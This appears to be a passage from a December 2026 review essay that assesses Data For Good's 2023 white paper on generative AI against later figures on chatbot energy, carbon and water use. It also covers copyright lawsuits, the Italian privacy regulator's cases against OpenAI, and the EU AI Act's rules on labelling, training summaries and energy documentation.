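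The server count is also hard to reconcile with 3.96 Wh per request. The 3,617 servers hold 28,936 GPUs. To use 23 GWh in a month, each GPU and its share of the server would have to draw about 1,100 watts continuously, but this type of GPU draws at most 400 watts. If every GPU ran at maximum power, and memory and other chips took the same share of energy as in the BLOOM trial, the servers would use about 11 GWh and the month's total would stay under 5,000 tonnes. Either OpenAI had at least twice as many servers or each request used less than half as much energy.

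Much lower estimates were available. In April 2023, xcorr's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gave 255,000 tonnes a year for a ChatGPT that had grown a hundredfold. That implies about 2,550 tonnes a year at its actual size, nearly 50 times less than the white paper's figure. The white paper also mentions another writer's range of 1 to 23 GWh a month. Its result matches the top of that range, but this does little to confirm it, because that writer's high scenario also used the BLOOM figure.

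### Newer figures per request

Companies have since published their own figures. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured Google's Gemini assistant in operation and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, about a sixteenth of the BLOOM figure of 3.96 Wh. Idle machines accounted for 10% of Gemini's energy use, compared with the 75% that went to keeping BLOOM loaded. The BLOOM figure was still a plausible guess for early 2023, because Google also reports that the energy of its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which would put it near 8 Wh in May 2024.

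In a June 2025 blog post, which Mytton quotes in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Altman said ChatGPT uses an average of 0.34 Wh per query. He did not explain how OpenAI calculated the figure or what it covers. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* independently estimated roughly 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. It attributes the difference from an older estimate of 3 Wh partly to better models and hardware, and partly to overly pessimistic assumptions about how much text each request involved.

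Carbon figures vary much more than energy figures. The white paper's inputs imply about 1.7 grams of CO2eq per request. In a 2025 life-cycle assessment with the environment agency ADEME, the French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer. Google reports 0.03 grams, partly because it subtracts its purchases of clean energy, which lowers its carbon intensity from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. Without that subtraction, its figure would be about 0.09 grams.

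Water figures depend just as much on what companies count. Mistral reports 45 millilitres per answer and Google reports 0.26. Google counts the water used to cool its data centres but leaves out the water that power plants use, as Mukherjee (2026) points out in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. The volunteers warned in 2023 that studies rarely measured water and that cutting carbon alone could shift the damage elsewhere.

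A median text prompt is also a poor guide to heavier use. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates, gives these reference values:

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Longer chat answer | 2.3 | 0.97–3.2 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

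By more recent estimates, the BLOOM figure would fit a long answer better than a typical one. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) cites estimates by Oviedo and colleagues of 0.31 Wh for a typical 300-token query and 3.91 Wh for one of 5,000 tokens.

The volunteers expected GPT-4 to use 10 to 100 times more energy than GPT-3, based on a rumour that it had 1,760 billion parameters. A page later, they repeated a leak that put the number at 170,000 billion, about a hundred times more. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) found that parameter count was a weak predictor of energy use, even weaker than output length. Many newer models activate only a small part of their parameters for each word.

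Total emissions are still uncertain because little is public about the number and type of requests. Electronics Media's *AI's Power Demand* puts ChatGPT at 1.17 trillion queries a year, or 3.2 billion a day, 16 times the white paper's assumption. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query and the same 390 grams per kilowatt-hour, ChatGPT would emit about 155,000 tonnes a year, somewhat more than the white paper's annual total for 2023. But the same article cites an outside estimate of 18.9 Wh for a medium-length request to GPT-5, which would make the total more than 50 times higher.

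### Does use outweigh training?

In the executive summary, the volunteers describe emissions from training as marginal compared with those from use. For ChatGPT, use would still emit more than training even if the inputs were far off. At 195 million requests a day, a month of use would match the 552 tonnes emitted in training GPT-3 if each request used only 0.22 Wh, which is less than Google or OpenAI reported for much more efficient systems in 2025. Even on xcorr's low estimate, emissions from use exceed those from training in under three months.

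Unlike ChatGPT, BLOOM had few users in the trial. It used 50.8 kWh a day, 72 times less than during training, and at that rate it would take 23 years to use as much energy as its training did.

Calling training "marginal" also goes too far for a company that keeps training new models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that training GPT-4 emitted about 15,000 tonnes, 27 times the figure for GPT-3 and more than the white paper's figure for a month of ChatGPT. Masley's *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?* puts training at about 40% of the energy that AI uses in the United States. Epoch AI now estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

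The volunteers cite a translation model at Meta, whose use caused 65% of its emissions over two years. Luccioni and colleagues cite the same study for Meta's machine learning as a whole, where use accounted for only about a third, and data management, storage and training for the rest. So use probably outweighs training for a popular chatbot, but training remains a large part of the footprint of the companies that make chatbots.

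### Televisions and the rebound effect

The volunteers also consider the emissions from what people do with generative AI, which can quickly exceed those from the data centre. In their example, personalised sales messages help Amazon sell 100 more televisions a day. At 400 kg of CO2eq over the life of each set, this would add 40 tonnes a day, or 14,600 tonnes a year, about 26 times the emissions from training GPT-3 (the volunteers write "around 25").

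"Les grands défis de l'IA générative" assumes, without evidence, that AI-written advertising sells extra televisions. Some buyers would have bought a set anyway, from another shop or a few months later. The example shows how large an indirect effect could be if it existed.

Data For Good lists the televisions among harmful new uses, next to its discussion of the rebound effect, in which total consumption rises after a technology becomes more efficient or easier to use. In road transport, the standard example, better engines lowered emissions per vehicle but also made driving cheaper, and European emissions still rose by 25% between 1990 and 2005. For generative AI, Data For Good cites the millions of people who now use a model to write emails they used to write without one.

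The later figures for ChatGPT fit this pattern, since the estimated energy per request has fallen about twelvefold while requests have risen about sixteenfold. But ChatGPT was only two months old in January 2023 and would have grown anyway. Measuring a rebound requires knowing how many requests people would have made without the efficiency gains. Coding agents are a more plausible case of rebound, because a developer's day with them takes as much energy as 6,300 short chat answers, and few employers would have paid for that much computing at 2023 prices.

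### Four levers for reduction

The volunteers name four ways to reduce the impact: technical optimisation, more restrained use, legislation and open-source models. They expect optimisation to help only to a limited extent. Google's 33-fold reduction suggests that they underestimated its effect on a single request, though Google's total electricity consumption kept growing from 2023 to 2024.

"Les grands défis de l'IA générative" puts digital sobriety first. For users, this means asking whether a template or an ordinary search engine would do. Data scientists should choose the smallest suitable model and reuse results already computed. The website thispersondoesnotexist.com, for example, generated only one artificial portrait per second and showed it to every visitor at that moment. Legislation would require providers to publish their impact and to encourage moderate use, for instance by limiting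 what their systems can do.

Open-source models save energy when developers reuse them instead of training their own. But the volunteers also write that nobody can estimate the total use of an open model, because anyone can run a copy. Openness may therefore reduce emissions from training while making emissions from use, which may be larger, harder to measure. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) has the same limit, estimating training emissions for models on Hugging Face but leaving their use to future work. Still, openness allowed Luccioni and colleagues to measure the footprint of a request to BLOOM, when OpenAI had published nothing comparable.

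### CodeCarbon and later tools

The volunteers advise data scientists to measure their models with CodeCarbon, free software that runs alongside a program, tracks the computer's electricity use and converts it into emissions. Luccioni and colleagues used it to obtain the 3.96 Wh figure in the BLOOM trial. At least two Data For Good volunteers are linked to the tool. The white paper credits Benoit Courty as a data scientist and Amine Saboni as a data engineer, and Elsworth and colleagues list both among CodeCarbon's authors in their reference for its May 2024 version.

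CodeCarbon only helps people who run the model themselves, which ChatGPT's users cannot do. Samuel Rincé, one of the white paper's authors, later co-wrote EcoLogits, a calculator that estimates a request's impact from the model's size and the answer's length. According to Elsworth and colleagues, EcoLogits estimates 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a short 50-token answer, far more than Google measured for Gemini.

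Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses another method to estimate the energy use of closed models. Its developers test open models on known hardware, match each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and project its energy use from theirs. The default setting assumes gas-fired electricity with a carbon intensity of 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, nearly seven times the value Google uses for itself, so two careful users can get very different carbon figures for the same request. A May 2026 report on AI and the environment by Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, summarises attempts to standardise such measurements.

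## Legal cases and the recommendations

The evidence in Chapter 2 of the white paper is a set of disputes over copyright and personal data, most of them still open in mid-2023, with short legal opinions from two contributors, the lawyers Claire Poirson and Imane Bello. The chapter contains no tests or calculations. Courts and legislators have since dealt with several of the disputes, and some of the volunteers' requests have become law.

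### Who owns an AI image

Jason Allen won first prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture he made with Midjourney. By his account, he spent more than 80 hours looking for the right prompt, ran it 600 to 900 times, and edited the three best images in Photoshop. It is not obvious whether this makes him the picture's author.

The US Copyright Office protected the text of Kris Kashtanova's graphic novel "Zarya of the Dawn" but refused to protect the individual images, which Kashtanova had made with Midjourney. The Office reasoned that Midjourney starts from random noise, so no prompt guarantees a particular picture. It also refused to register copyright in an image that an inventor named Thaler said his algorithm had created on its own. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case in March 2026,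 which left the Office's position on purely AI-generated works standing.

Poirson and Bello explain that French copyright protects a work if it bears the mark of its author's personality, regardless of its merit or the tools used. Authors do not register their work, but prove their right when someone copies it. An AI cannot hold copyright because it has no legal personality. Allen's hours of selection and editing might count for more in France than in the United States, since a random starting point does not rule out a personal contribution. But Poirson and Bello cite no French judgment on an AI image, so this is only what the general rule seems to imply.

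### Opting out of secret training data

Training raises a separate copyright question, because developers copy millions of works to build a model. In September 2022, the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski appeared in more than 90,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that collects images made with the generator Stable Diffusion. Picasso's name appeared in about 2,000. Imitations of Rutkowski's style soon crowded out his own pictures in search results.

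EU Directive 2019/790 permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, on content that is publicly accessible online unless the author opts out. Poirson and Bello say that in practice the author has to ask the AI company to remove the works from its training data. OpenAI and Midjourney did not publish their training data, so artists could not know whether their works were in it. The company Spawning was able to build HaveIBeenTrained, a search site for LAION's collections of more than 5 billion images, only because those collections were public. Spawning says that over a billion images have since been removed from the data.

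Data For Good therefore asks decision-makers to consider an opt-in system, in which developers may use a work only if the artist agrees first. It would then be up to the developer to seek permission, but this would not solve the problem of secrecy, because an artist who had never agreed would still need to discover and prove that a company had used the work.

A French bill by the senator Laure Darcos addresses this problem of proof. According to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), its single article would require courts in civil disputes to presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication, such as the model's output, made this plausible. The provider could then try to prove otherwise. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, opposes the bill on grounds of technological sovereignty and competitiveness and would prefer a tax.

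The Senate adopted the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to Satellifacts' *PPL IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). It was on the National Assembly's agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for the Socialist group's proposals, but Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports that the deputies ran out of time to examine it. The bill is therefore not law, and passing it would not introduce opt-in.

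### The copyright lawsuits since 2023

The white paper mentions several pending cases, including the photo agency Getty Images' suit in London against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. The High Court ruled in November 2025 but did not decide the main question. Getty had withdrawn its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025).

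That left a claim of secondary infringement, which Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that importing and distributing the model in Britain infringed its copyright because training it there would have done so. The judge rejected this because the model does not store copies of the photographs. Mills notes that the court did hold Stability AI liable for trademark infringement in some outputs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* covers the appeal, which reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so it will probably not settle whether training in Britain would be lawful.

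American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The volunteers thought this defence could be weakened by the Supreme Court's May 2023 decision against Andy Warhol's use of a photograph of Prince. The defence has since failed in at least one AI case. An appeals court upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against a former rival in legal research in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The rival's product was a search tool that competed directly with Thomson Reuters, so the ruling may not carry over to a chatbot. Mills also reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion after a judge found that it had stored more than 7 million pirated books, but that finding was about how the company obtained the books.

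The volunteers wrote in 2023 that the copyright question was "far from settled", and that remains true in December 2026. In the EU, the Court of Justice has yet to rule on it. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes an opinion in which an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers reproduce news articles. The judges do not have to follow the opinion.

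### ChatGPT in Italy

The volunteers are more confident about personal data. Their main case is that of the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, which in February 2023 had already restricted Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot, partly to protect children. On 31 March it announced an immediate temporary ban on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data through ChatGPT, and gave four reasons:

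1. OpenAI did not tell people enough about the data it collected on them, whether or not they used ChatGPT.
2. It had no legal basis for using personal data on a massive scale to train its models.
3. ChatGPT could make false statements about people, who had no means of correcting or deleting them.
4. OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

The second reason matters most for other developers. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on certain legal bases, including consent, the performance of a contract, and the company's legitimate interests if these do not override people's rights. OpenAI has a contract with ChatGPT's users, but it can provide the chatbot without training new models on their conversations. The Garante concluded that the contract did not cover training.

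On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to publish an information notice, use consent or legitimate interests instead of the contract as its legal basis for processing personal data, and let people object to the use of their data for training. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves, introduce an age check, and run an information campaign. The Garante lifted the ban on 28 April, four weeks after announcing it, once OpenAI had added the notice, an objection procedure and a date-of-birth question.

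The Garante had asked OpenAI to correct false statements about people, but OpenAI offered deletion instead. Data For Good lists both without commenting on the difference, which matters to anyone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. Correcting one fact in a language model is harder than editing a database entry, so a developer may find it easier to block answers about a person than to correct them.

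*Les grands défis de l'IA générative* concludes from the Garante's case against OpenAI that Europe did not have to wait for a new AI law, because the GDPR already applied. The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, and it binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. This is persuasive, since the Garante used a regulation in force since 2018 to make an American company change its product within a month. But OpenAI complied without a court deciding whether the Garante was right about training.

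### The annulled fine

No court has decided the question since, either. In December 2024, the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). Its reasons included the missing legal basis, the poor information, the lack of age checks, and OpenAI's failure to report a data breach of 20 March 2023 or run the campaign ordered that April. On 18 March 2026, Rome's ordinary court annulled the decision without examining any of these alleged violations (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

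The court found that the Garante was no longer the competent authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority recognised on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the court held that a pending case must move to the lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision.

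The judgment therefore does little to undermine the volunteers' conclusion. One of OpenAI's ten grounds disputed the Garante's reasons for applying the GDPR to the company from ChatGPT's launch, but the court did not rule on it. The court also did not annul the emergency ban of 2023. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take up the alleged breaches, and notes that AI companies now have a strategic reason to choose their country of establishment carefully.

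The volunteers' forecast of enforcement has proved less accurate. They expected other European authorities to follow Italy with sanctions, and noted that the French authority, the CNIL, had opened three investigations of ChatGPT by the end of May 2023. Two followed complaints about false information, one of them from the deputy Éric Bothorel. But Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one final decision on generative AI, the one the Rome court annulled. The Garante also fined Replika's maker 5 million euros in 2025, but this is still very little enforcement for three years. According to the Rome judgment, other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

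### Three lists of advice

The recommendations come in three lists with English titles. In "Don't believe the hype", the volunteers ask users to check answers against several sources, name the model when they republish its output, limit their use to what is necessary, and keep passwords, personal data and confidential information out of their prompts.

Some of this advice is less practical. "Les grands défis de l'IA générative" suggests that artists type their own names into image generators to see whether a model imitates them. A good imitation may be a clue that the developer used their work, but a model trained on that work could still imitate it badly. The white paper also advises users who suspect a chatbot of bias to contact the CNIL or the competition authority, but omits the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman that handles discrimination complaints.

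The "Keep on working" recommendations are for data scientists, who should document their sources and the licences attached to them, check for bias at every stage from training data to answers, and publish the footprint of training and use. The volunteers favour models that can cite their sources, and ask data scientists to consider a simpler, more explainable model where one would be good enough. The last recommendation is probably the most useful of these, because it serves several of the white paper's aims and needs no new law.

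In "Safe and sound", the volunteers recommend that decision-makers require labels on AI-generated content, audits of prompts and answers, opt-in for artists, and transparency about environmental impact. They address this list to both company managers and public policymakers, whose powers are very different. A manager can refuse to buy a model whose maker discloses nothing, but cannot change copyright law. A legislator can make disclosure compulsory for everyone. The volunteers often leave it unclear which of the two should act, so each could reasonably assume that a request is meant for the other.

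### What became law

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when the white paper came out, and the volunteers expected it to take effect in 2025. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start on different dates. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved some of these dates. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

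| Request in 2023 | EU rule in December 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | Providers must mark output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose training sources | Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Publish environmental impact | The same providers must document energy use for the authorities | Same dates as for summaries |
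| Check for bias | Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Opt-in for artists | None; providers must have a policy for respecting opt-outs | – |

The marking rule took full effect three days ago, at the December deadline for older systems given in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The original proposal would have given those systems until February 2027, according to agentliability-eu's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026). The volunteers wanted a visible label on every kind of content, including advertising, along with the prompt and the training sources, rather than only a mark that software can detect. The Act requires visible disclosure of deepfakes and of some texts on matters of public interest, but not of ordinary AI-written advertisements. Cobalt's *Digital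 Omnibus on AI* adds that the code of practice on marking is voluntary.

The duties on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* records eleven changes and finds that none rolled back a duty already in force. But the training summaries are less useful to artists than the volunteers had hoped. They describe the main collections and sources without listing every work, so a photographer may learn from them that a developer used a certain website, but not whether it used a certain photograph.

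The energy rule falls further short of the recommendations. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. They give this documentation to the authorities on request, so the public has no right to see it. The volunteers had asked for transparency about all the resources a model requires and its indirect effects, not only kilowatt-hours and CO2. Most open-source models are exempt even from the energy documentation.

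The main duties on bias are delayed and cover only high-risk systems. Bias is hard to test for without knowing which group each person belongs to, so the amendment now lets developers and users of AI systems that are not high-risk process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct it. They may do so only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. The amendment therefore permits the audits that the volunteers wanted but does not require them.

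### Monitoring sensitive requests

One of the volunteers' requests conflicts with their own advice on privacy. They ask data scientists to track what users request and how models answer on sensitive subjects such as security and politics, to prevent misuse. They also want decision-makers to insist that companies at least document these requests and answers, including on health, advertising and the environment. Yet they tell users to limit the data they give to these same companies. In chapter 2, they also warn that people confide in chatbots about their mental health, and that a bug in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users messages from other people's conversations.

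A record of questions about health and politics would contain some of the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Users can leave out their names, but they cannot ask for help with depression without mentioning it.

The conflict is partly avoidable. The volunteers suggest elsewhere that auditors use lists of prompts written for the purpose, which would show how a model answers questions about vaccines or elections without reading anyone's conversations. A filter can also block a dangerous request without storing it. Finding out what people ask requires real conversations, but a company could count them by subject and delete the text. "Les grands défis de l'IA générative" sets no limits on how long companies may keep the records or who may read them.

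EU legislators faced a similar problem in 2026 when they banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The amending regulation suggests that providers could track and report misuse, but "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". The white paper does not include this limit, although the regulation does not explain in that passage how providers can track and report misuse while complying with it.

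### The ethics committee's opinion

The French digital ethics committee, the CNPEN, published its opinion no. 7 on generative AI in the same month as the white paper. *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* starts from a similar view, that the debate is stuck between salvation and apocalypse and distracts from concrete problems. Like Data For Good, the committee asks designers to choose good training sources. Ten of its 22 recommendations concern design and research, and twelve concern governance. This grouping is a little clearer than a single list for decision-makers, but the committee also addresses "economic actors and public authorities" together when it urges caution about the speed of adoption.

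The volunteers and the CNPEN differ more on restricting models. The volunteers want filters and close tracking of sensitive subjects, while the CNPEN warns designers against "over-policing" models and asks them to keep restrictions proportionate to proven risks. The CNPEN also proposes a publicly backed centre for research and training on AI and society, whereas the volunteers mostly rely on existing bodies such as the CNIL.
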